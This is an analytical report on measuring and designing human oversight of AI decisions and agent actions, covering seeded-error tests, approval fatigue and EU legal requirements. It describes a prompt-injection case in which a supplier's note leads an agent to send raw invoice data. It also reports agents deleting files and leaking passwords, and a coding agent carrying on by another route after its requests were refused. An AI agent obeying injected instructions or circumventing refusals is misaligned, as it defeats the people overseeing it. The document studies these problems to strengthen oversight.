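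The distinction also helps an office choose a remedy. One-click overriding lowers the threshold, while showing all six months of earnings should make wrong refusals easier to recognise and so raise *d′*. Accuracy alone can't separate the two effects because, as *Beyond accuracy* explains, an overseer's accuracy can change when they get better at telling sound work from flawed work or when they become more suspicious. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a similar criticism of studies that measure only accuracy and agreement with the AI. Two screen designs can score alike on both while leading people to demand different amounts of evidence.

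The single scale and the matching bell curves are simplifications, and Gan and Gan recommend a different index when the data don't fit these assumptions. The value of *d′* also depends on both the person and the task. The physicians in the intensive-care simulation stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1.5. That is well below 2.58, but the difference may be due more to the difficulty of dosing sepsis patients than to the physicians.

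### Override quotas

A manager who suspects rubber-stamping might require reviewers to override some minimum share of decisions. In the example, the sparing team overrides about 4% of outputs and the ready team 14%. The sparing team could meet a 14% quota by lowering its threshold, which would raise its catch rate to 90%, or by keeping its threshold and overriding another 100 files at random. The manager would see the same override rate either way, but the random overrides would correct about two errors and create about 98. If a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a wrong override, total harm would rise from about 410 to about 470.

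Minimum override quotas also go out of date. If developers cut the system's error rate to 1%, a 5% quota requires reviewers to overturn 50 of every 1,000 decisions when only 10 are wrong, so even perfect reviewers would have to overturn 40 correct ones. Maximum quotas limit how many errors reviewers can correct. If reviewers may override only 1% of decisions and the system is wrong 5% of the time, they can catch at most 20% of its errors.

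*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that measures against automation bias can make people discount an AI's output too much, but adds that overcorrecting may serve the purpose of oversight better than undercorrecting. The worked example supports that view when missed errors are much more harmful than false overrides. An office that wants reviewers to override more readily can tell them how it weighs the two mistakes. This gives them a reason to override when they are less certain, without rewarding random overrides. The office needs to measure both the catch rate and the false override rate to find out whether this works.

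### Seeded errors in airport screening

An office can measure the catch rate by putting outputs it knows are wrong into the queue and counting how many of them reviewers override. Airports have done the same on a large scale with simulated threats, because real bombs and guns turn up in passengers' bags too rarely to show how well screeners catch them. Fobes and McAnulty (1995), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System (SPEARS)*, planned a test of the technique for the US Federal Aviation Administration.

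Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether it was a fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. If not, staff inspect the bag further. Airports typically add fakes to 1% to 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). Airports also hope that more frequent targets will counter the prevalence effect and that feedback will keep screeners motivated.

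Buser and colleagues analysed how 728 screeners at one European airport responded to fakes over four years, a total of 1.2 million responses. To check whether scores on the fakes reflected real skill, they used 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of these items on average. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fakes had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

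Screeners scored higher on the fakes than on the covert tests, so a screener who catches 90% of fakes probably catches fewer than 90% of real weapons. Scores also rose over the four years, but the data can't show whether the screeners improved or came to recognise the stored images. Screeners also reject bags for other reasons, such as too much liquid, so the researchers had no usable figures for false alarms and could measure the catch rate but not *d′*.

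Gan and Gan recommend recording false alarms in the test, since a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The benefits office would therefore need to include correct decisions in the test as well as wrong ones. It could take closed claims whose correct decisions it has verified, change the names, and attach either the correct decision or a wrong one.

### What can go wrong with seeded errors

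Reviewers may recognise the fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images that an airport's machines had produced. They judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The rate was 65% when the software put a weapon among loose items in a tray and 8% when it put one in a bag. If fakes look artificial, scores will be too high, and screeners may start to look for flaws in the images instead of weapons. In the benefits office, a reviewer might notice that every seeded claim has an old date or an unusual case number.

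Seeded errors also test reviewers only on the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all deletions of information. People may find different errors hard, but a benefits office that planted only wrong figures would not learn whether its reviewers notice a missing payslip.

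A seeded test can also be mistaken for a real threat. At Atlanta's airport in April 2006, a screener saw what looked like an explosive and pressed the button that should have identified it as a test, but the system did not respond. Officials closed the security checkpoints for two hours, according to AviationPros' *Glitch caused Atlanta airport shutdown*. The Associated Press' *Security scare disrupts planes* (2006) reported that the alarm affected at least 120 flights. SecurityInfoWatch's *TSA Says Screener Goof Caused Evacuation at Chicago Midway* (2004) reported that stored test images led to evacuations at three American airports in December 2004 because screeners had not logged off properly at a shift change.

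In a benefits office, the greater danger is not a false alarm about a fake but that a reviewer approves a seeded refusal and a real person receives the letter. The office should therefore never plant errors in live claims, and its payment and letter systems should block every seeded case number whatever the reviewer decides. Someone outside the review team should also keep a list of the seeded cases in case the block fails.

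Reviewers may resent being tested in secret, especially if a low score has consequences for them. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their scores. The airport studies measured detection, so they don't show how much resentment such testing causes or whether that resentment affects the work. An office can at least tell reviewers that it uses seeds, as the airport in the study by Buser and colleagues did, and explain what it will do with the results.

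Reviewers who know about seeded tests may be more careful during them, so Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, think the tests probably overstate real detection. They still recommend seeded tests for staff who check the work of AI agents at AI companies, and point out that American clinical laboratories already have to process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't. Outside testers have planted failures to test the companies' automated monitors, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

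### How many seeds are enough

If a reviewer catches 18 of 30 seeded errors, the best estimate of the catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 75%. The reviewer may be missing more than half of such errors or only a quarter. A colleague who catches 22 of 30 may be no better. To estimate the rate to within about five percentage points, the office would need around 370 seeded errors.

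Collecting enough seeded errors takes weeks. If the office seeded errors at the airport's rate of 2.9%, the three reviewers would see about four a day among their 135 files and spend half an hour a day on them. Each reviewer would need more than four weeks to see 30, and the team would need about 19 weeks to see 370.

Comparing individuals takes longer. Buser and colleagues measure reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, and recommend at least 0.8 if low scores have consequences for the screener. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 fakes per screener. In the last half-year of the study, when most scores were close to the top, it took 324, and 82% of screeners had not seen that many. The benefits office would need its own figure, but it should expect to judge the team long before it can judge any one reviewer. Reporting only team results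 might also reduce resentment.

Estimating reviewers' ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones requires correct outputs too. Gan and Gan calculate that if people catch half the errors and wrongly reject 5% of correct work, testing them on 100 wrong and 100 correct cases gives an estimate of *d′* with a standard error of about 0.25. The true value could be half a point higher or lower. Increasing the number of correct cases to 400 reduces the standard error to 0.16. The extra cases help because people rarely reject correct work, so a small sample contains only a few false overrides.

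### Review time, appeals and blind second review

A very short review time can show that no real review took place. Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each rejection, which is too short to read a medical file. The office could work out the minimum time needed to open six payslips and flag approvals that took less. It couldn't assume that the other approvals were careful, because a file may stay open while the reviewer answers the phone or reads without questioning anything. Faster review isn't necessarily worse, either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an AI agent's errors sooner and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

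Time is a more direct measure when delay causes harm. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the time from an AI's action until someone has dealt with the problem. They cite an incident at OpenAI in which an automated monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A company that measured only the time until review began would have recorded a quick response.

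Successful appeals reveal real errors that got past the reviewer, including kinds nobody thought to seed. But if only 5% of people appeal, 20 wrong refusals a day lead to about one appeal a day. A fall in successful appeals may mean that reviewers have improved, that fewer people know they can appeal, or that the appeal body has become stricter. An appeal may also succeed because the claimant sends a payslip the reviewer never had. Appeals reveal almost nothing about wrong payments.

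In a blind second review, another caseworker decides a random sample of claims from the file alone, without seeing the system's answer or the first reviewer's. This covers wrong payments as well as wrong refusals, and it uses the system's real errors. But the second caseworker also makes mistakes. Suppose that 2.95% of final decisions are wrong and the second caseworker decides 90% of claims correctly, with mistakes unrelated to the earlier ones. The second caseworker will disagree with about 124 decisions in 1,000, of which only 27 are wrong. An office that counted every disagreement as an error would conclude that more than 12% of its decisions were wrong.

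Someone with more time therefore has to settle the disagreements. Even then, the office will miss errors that both reviewers made. Blind review is also slow when errors are rare. To find 30 outputs that the system got wrong, the office would have to review about 600 random claims, which takes 80 hours at eight minutes each. Reviewers can read 30 seeds in four hours. An office could use seeds for regular measurement and a smaller blind sample to check that the seeds resemble the errors its system makes.

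### Better than the AI, or no worse than the person

Suppose the office finds that 2.95% of its final decisions are wrong. The system alone gets 5% wrong, and a caseworker who decides from the file alone gets 10% wrong, so reviewed decisions are more accurate than either. Results are often mixed. If 7% of final decisions were wrong, claimants would be better off than when caseworkers decided everything, but review would be adding more errors to the system's output than it removed.

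Comparing the team with the person alone shows whether introducing the system has harmed claimants, and comparing it with the AI alone shows whether the reviewers are worth having. An office should make both comparisons and count harm as well as errors. The team that overrides readily makes twice as many wrong decisions as the system alone. But if a missed error counts 20 times as much as a wrong override, the team causes about 190 units of harm and the system alone causes 1,000.

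Experiments suggest that it is much easier for a person working with AI to outperform the person alone than to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experimental studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than this baseline when people alone outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI alone outperformed people.

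Most of those studies used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a self-updating meta-analysis of generative AI by the same researchers. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations (interval 0.45 to 0.61), but did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (interval 0.18 to 0.52).

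AI agents did the searching, selection and data extraction for the new analysis. The researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage, and they warn that the agents may have missed studies or misread figures. Only 171 of the 1,955 results include the AI working alone. The results also vary widely and cover creative work as well as decisions, so the averages can't predict results in a benefits office. People and AI together did better when they divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. This is a correlation, but it fits the argument for giving reviewers selected files instead of asking them to redo all of the system's work.

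### Agreement and influence

To compare review with the person alone, the office has to know what the person would have decided without the AI. High agreement with the AI doesn't show this, because reviewers may have reached the same answers anyway. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed four medical studies in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Their influence index measures how much closer the diagnoses moved to the AI's answers, after allowing for agreement by chance.

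| Study | Clinicians | Final answers that matched the AI's | Answers changed after seeing the AI's | Influence index | Share of matching answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 7 | 72% | 24% | 0.27 | 4% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 79% | 10% | 0.18 | 27% |
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 8% | 0.13 | 11% |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 71% | 6% | 0.00 | 9% |

(The paper gives a total of 330 clinicians, but the four groups it describes add up to 314.)

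Clinicians agreed with the AI about equally often on the X-rays and the MRI scans, but the AI influenced them far more on the X-rays. The radiologists who read the MRI scans mostly kept their first answers, including many that the AI would have corrected. The agreement rate for the ECGs is misleading for a different reason, because more than a quarter of the answers that matched the AI's were wrong.

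The X-ray result comes from only seven orthopaedists and 12 images, so it is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about orthopaedists. The index also rises when people switch to a wrong answer, so a high index isn't necessarily good. On the X-rays, about 70% of the changes were improvements, and the rest replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one.

The benefits office can collect the same data from the claims that reviewers judge before seeing the system's answer. For each claim, it would record the reviewer's first decision, the system's decision and the final decision, and have someone establish the right answer for a random sample. It could then count separately how often reviewers missed an error and how often they decided correctly at first but then accepted the system's wrong answer, as many participants in the heart-sound experiment did.

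## Approving the actions of AI agents

In the earlier sections, the reviewer judged a finished output, such as a refusal or a diagnosis. An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task in steps, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or making payments. Many agents ask a person for permission before some of these steps, so the reviewer judges a series of actions instead of one result.

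Suppose the benefits office hands its claims to an agent. For the woman with irregular earnings, the agent asks to open a payslip, enter €1,640 as her monthly income, run the eligibility calculation, close the claim and send a standard letter. Each request looks routine, and none mentions a refusal. At five requests per claim, 1,000 claims a day would produce 5,000 requests, leaving the office's three reviewers about 13 seconds for each.

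*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of problem a cumulative authorization failure. In its example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. To spot the problem, the reviewer would have to know how the agent made the file several steps earlier.

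Even a single request can be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command is at most three words long, but a user who approves it also approves whatever the script contains. A long command can also obscure a small change. OpenAI's coding agent Codex once asked to run a dense multi-line script just to replace one word in a file.

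### Approval rates and a test with dangerous commands

The best-known figures come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. It used the term "approval fatigue" for people approving so many requests that they stop paying close attention. By August 2026 the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

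Like any override rate, these figures prove little unless we know how many commands were dangerous. If only one in 1,000 was dangerous, a perfect reviewer would have approved 99.9% of all commands. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, since users may have become less careful or the agent may have made fewer requests worth rejecting.

Anthropic also got better evidence from a coding study of 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 16%) stopped the command.

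Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Fatigue would produce this pattern, but so might differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start.

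People might take more care with their own files than in a test environment. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The post doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. If they did so 3% of the time, as ordinary users do, their *d′* would be about 0.8, much closer to Team B's 0.4 than to Team A's 3.1.

People stopped a larger share of unsafe actions in two academic experiments than in Anthropic's test. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers stopped 45% of unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary permission prompt. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent. Those who approved every action separately stopped roughly 60% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task, judging by the published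 totals. But half of the requests were unsafe in the first experiment and 7 of 18 in the second, compared with one per session in Anthropic's test. People miss rare targets more often, so Anthropic's lower figure is probably closer to everyday work, where dangerous commands are even rarer.

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, had a commercial interest in the result. It published the test while announcing that automatic screening of actions would replace most permission requests as the default for many customers. Anthropic says this screening stopped 89% of the same commands. A low figure for human reviewers helped to justify the change, so an independent repeat of the test would be valuable. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers depend on), where a human catch rate of 13.6% would be least acceptable.

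### What developers do with permission requests

Independent studies also suggest that permission requests often fail, though none measures how often users catch harmful actions. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents that misused their access to files. Some agents wiped whole drives, and others overwrote source code or leaked passwords. Problems with user review contributed in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, a setting that programmers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the request gave too little information about what the command would do. A few reports involved both.

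More careful reading would not have helped in most of the 80 cases, because the user had switched off permission requests. The researchers attribute this choice to the hundreds of prompts users would otherwise have had to answer in a session. Outside these reports, Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission requests switched off.

The 290 reports cannot show how often review fails, because people rarely report publicly the disasters that a reviewer prevented. Only 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Mistakes by the AI model contributed to the problems in 168 reports, and failures of the software that runs the agent contributed to those in 218, so better review would have removed only one of several causes.

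For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

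The share who claimed to read carefully is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% of testers who stopped a dangerous command. The two groups did different work, but people's reports of their own checking are unreliable, as shown by the pilots who "remembered" cues that had not been there. Salerno and colleagues also warn against software that learns from past approvals. If someone approves the same kind of request twenty times because they are tired, an agent that stops asking is wrongly treating those approvals as a preference.

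Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, which was not significantly different from the 67% of other developers who did so. Finished code can look fine even if the agent read a password file while writing it, so a careful reader of the code could miss the problem.

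The "at least one type" threshold was easy to meet because the survey listed seven types. For single types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can also be sensible. More worryingly, developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show what caused the difference, but it gives little reason to think that knowing about such problems makes people check more.

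### Approving the plan

An agent can describe what it intends to do before it starts, so that the user approves one plan instead of dozens of steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably read plans more closely, but they may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans. Anthropic's test used dangerous commands, and a similar test with dangerous plans would show whether people notice those.

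Reviewing an agent's plan is a good way to catch misunderstandings. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a program). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A plan that named the server would have exposed the ambiguity. Of the developers Wu and colleagues asked, 65% said they step in when an agent misunderstands the task or heads in the wrong direction, compared with 34% who said they step in because of a risky or destructive command.

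But an agent may depart from its plan. In the invoice example, the user could have approved a good plan before the agent read the supplier's note. Experienced developers still tend to treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, according to research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi. The approved plan therefore needs to set limits that the software enforces. If the benefits office approves a plan to read six payslips and propose a decision, the software should block the agent from sending a letter.

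A reviewer should be able to rule out an aim, such as contacting a claimant, as well as a particular command. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had refused several requests from Codex. The agent then stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

### Showing effects instead of commands

Hossain and colleagues tested what a permission request should contain. They assigned 80 unpaid volunteers to four versions of the request, and each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's original instructions. The most detailed version stated the combined effect of the agent's steps. For the invoices, it stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw rows and would now send it to the auditor. The reviewer had to decide whether the instructions allowed that.

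| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests stopped | Safe requests rejected | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers rejected more safe requests when they had more information, so they may have become somewhat more suspicious. They also got better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, since *d′* rises from about 1.3 in the top row to 1.8 in the bottom row.

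Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The evidence that also stating the combined effect helps is weaker. After adjustment, the statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the analysis. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the statement. The statement's accuracy also depends on the software that traces the agent's steps, which detected 89% of violations in a separate test.

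Reading about effects takes time. Someone who receives 100 requests a day would spend about 27 minutes on them at the speed in the top row and 55 minutes at the speed in the bottom row. Busy people would probably not keep that up, so an organisation that wants informative requests also has to send fewer of them.

### Undoing actions and asking less often

One way to ask users for approval less often is to make the agent's actions reversible. In 40% of the file-damage reports with a known outcome, the user could not fully recover the data. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem called YoloFS that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It asks for permission in advance only when an action can't be undone, such as reading a secret.

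The researchers gave Claude Code 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as deleting source files. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten of them. With YoloFS, the agent saw a list of changed files after each command and undid the damage in eight projects. In the other three, the agent mistook the damage for a normal part of the task, but the real files were still intact and the user could have rejected the changes. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS and Codex each needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone.

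A program answered the permission requests in these tests, so they don't show whether a person would have spotted the damage in the last three projects. In one of them, a script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. The agent treated this as normal, and a hurried user looking through a list of changes could easily agree. Being able to undo changes gives the user more time to find an error, but someone still has to find it, and a filesystem can't undo a payment or a sent email.

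Yan's experiment suggests that receiving fewer requests does not necessarily make people review them more carefully. One group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and opening private data. This reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group stopped 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who were asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1).

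People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 actions that went beyond the task and took effect, so few happened because of the rules alone. Yan compared complete designs that differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why people with rules approved more. Perhaps they felt that the rules already protected them. "Never" rules would have stopped the overreach without relying on anyone's attention, but people seldom chose them.

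In the benefits office, managers could set the firm rules and sort the agent's actions by whether the office can undo them.

| Action | Can the office undo it? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Read the claimant's payslips and calculate an average | Nothing needs undoing | The agent goes ahead |
| Enter the income and mark the claim as refused | Yes, until the letter goes out | The agent goes ahead, and the software keeps the old values |
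| Send the refusal and stop the payments | Not fully, if she loses her flat | A reviewer approves it first |
| Open other people's files or send data outside the office | No | The software blocks it |

For the woman's claim, the reviewer would receive one request instead of five. It should state the effect, for example that the letter will end her housing support, and that the agent used one payslip out of six. This request is almost the same as the proposed refusal an ordinary AI system would have sent, so the office can choose which refusals need a full review and design the screen as it would for any other output.

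### Whether better requests are enough

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents, as companies now build them, makes people worse at oversight ("oversight degrades the overseer"). An agent produces more material than anyone can follow, so its user starts to approve by habit. The user also gets less practice at the underlying work and loses some of the skill needed to recognise mistakes. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, they may produce agents whose plans are confidently worded, easy to skim and easy to approve.

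The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's test and practitioners' own accounts support the claim that people approve more carelessly as requests pile up. The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies give mixed evidence that people lose skill. Mitchell and colleagues present the effect on training as a possibility rather than an observed result. Their concern is reasonable, because if people approve 97% of harmless commands and 86% of dangerous ones, an approval is very weak evidence that a command was safe, and a developer who trained on approvals would reward both kinds almost equally.

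The paper partly accepts the objection that better tools will solve the problem. It recommends several of the same measures, including limits on what an agent may do alone, review of finished batches of work and explicit checks before consequential steps. But it argues that a tired reviewer can't make good use of even a clear request, and that no interface can fix a badly planned working day. It therefore also recommends breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI and planted errors to test attention.

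Plans, statements of an action's effects, and reversible actions should reduce fatigue, because they leave the reviewer with fewer and clearer decisions. They don't preserve the reviewer's skill, and reversibility could erode it, because people see fewer mistakes when an agent undoes its own. Regular work without the agent would therefore matter more for reviewers in an office that has made the agent's requests easy to handle.

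Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that whoever approves an action should not benefit from it. This is difficult for a programmer working alone, who wants the task finished and has to approve every step towards it. A benefits office can separate the two roles more easily, by having someone other than the caseworker who needs to clear the queue approve the agent's refusals.

The paper doesn't test its remedies, and the experiments on permission requests lasted one session at most. A longer trial could show whether people get worse at catching dangerous actions because they receive too many poor requests or simply because they work with agents. An organisation could randomly assign some staff to receive ordinary requests and others to receive only a few, each stating the action's effects. Every few weeks, it could plant a harmless imitation of a dangerous action. If both groups caught fewer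 of these after six months, better requests would not be enough. The organisation could then have half of each group regularly work without agents and see whether they caught more.

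## What the law requires of a human reviewer

Some laws apply only to decisions that a machine makes alone. If the benefits office lets its system refuse the woman's housing claim with no human involved, it needs a legal basis for doing so and has to offer safeguards. If a caseworker clicks "accept" first, those duties may no longer apply, even though the woman receives the same letter and nobody has looked at her payslips. This gives the office a reason to add a token reviewer, so lawmakers and courts have had to define what counts as real review.

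### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

The best-known legal rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a refusal of housing support does. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

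The EU's data protection authorities tried to close the loophole in guidelines they finalised in 2018. Under these guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A caseworker who looked at only one of the woman's six payslips would fail this test, so the refusal would count as an automated decision despite the signature.

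The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed because it suspected fraud. Uber argued that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that a specialised team of employees made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it because Uber had not shown that the employees played more than a symbolic part. Uber had not explained, for example, what qualifications and knowledge they had. An organisation that relies on human review should therefore expect to have to prove that its reviewers play more than a symbolic part, which is hard if nobody recorded what they looked at.

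The German credit agency SCHUFA predicts how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the predictions to banks. Someone who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general description and argued that the bank made the decision. But the bank couldn't have explained the calculation, because it didn't know it. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract (C-634/21). SCHUFA can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

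The court did not define how strong the influence has to be. In the case before it, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. But a bank's staff might also refuse nearly everyone with a poor score because they examine each application and independently agree, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether they are relying on the score. The bank could find out by having staff assess some applications before they see the score, though the ruling doesn't require that.

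Article 22 also makes it harder to follow the advice to concentrate reviewers on selected files. If three reviewers read 135 of the day's 1,000 claims, the system alone decides the other 865, and the office would normally need a national law that authorises this. Without one, the office would have to obtain legal authority for some automated decisions, perhaps only those that grant a claim, or hire enough people to read every file. Having the reviewers skim every file would probably not count as meaningful review, and it caught fewer errors than routing in the earlier example.

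Article 22 still has its original wording, but it may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which organisations may take automated decisions. Member states' governments resisted. Their first compromise text apparently dropped the change, which EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A second draft, from April, kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The draft also clarified that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it instead.

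The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament will start once its members have agreed on theirs (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). If the April clarification becomes law, banks will find it easier to automate loan decisions, though applicants could still ask for a person to intervene. Little would change for a benefits office, because it acts under a statute rather than a contract.

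### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act also applies when a system only assists a human decision, such as a caseworker's decision on a benefits claim. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is entitled to essential public benefits. The provider, the company that develops the system, can argue that the system isn't high-risk because it doesn't materially influence decisions, but this exception doesn't cover systems that profile people.

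The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, decide not to use the system at all, and stop it safely. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to take.

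Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve every output, because oversight measures have to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Under the Act, the benefits office could review selected files and audit the rest, but it would still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR.

Article 14 names automation bias, which few laws do, but it only requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware" that they may over-rely on the system. A provider might claim that a page in the manual does this, but participants in Skitka's flight simulation followed most of the aid's wrong instructions despite a warning.

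A regulator who wanted to require more than awareness could rely on the word "effectively". If experienced reviewers miss most of a system's errors in a realistic test, it is hard to argue that people can effectively oversee it. The duty doesn't apply yet, so no court has had to decide whether "effectively" requires that much.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces on camera footage. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks are sensible, but the article doesn't require hiding the first person's answer from the second. The rule also doesn't apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

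The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also monitor the system, and must suspend its use and inform the authorities if there is reason to think that it endangers people's health, safety or rights. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms that the 2026 amendments didn't change the staffing rule. The Polish employment advisers whose managers forbade overrides would have lacked authority in this sense, whatever their formal powers. Article 26 doesn't mention time, though "support" could be read to include enough of it.

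An article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart shows who is responsible for reviewing but not whether they are competent or ever disagree with the system. The Act requires deployers to keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, but those logs could show what the system proposed without showing which payslips the reviewer opened.

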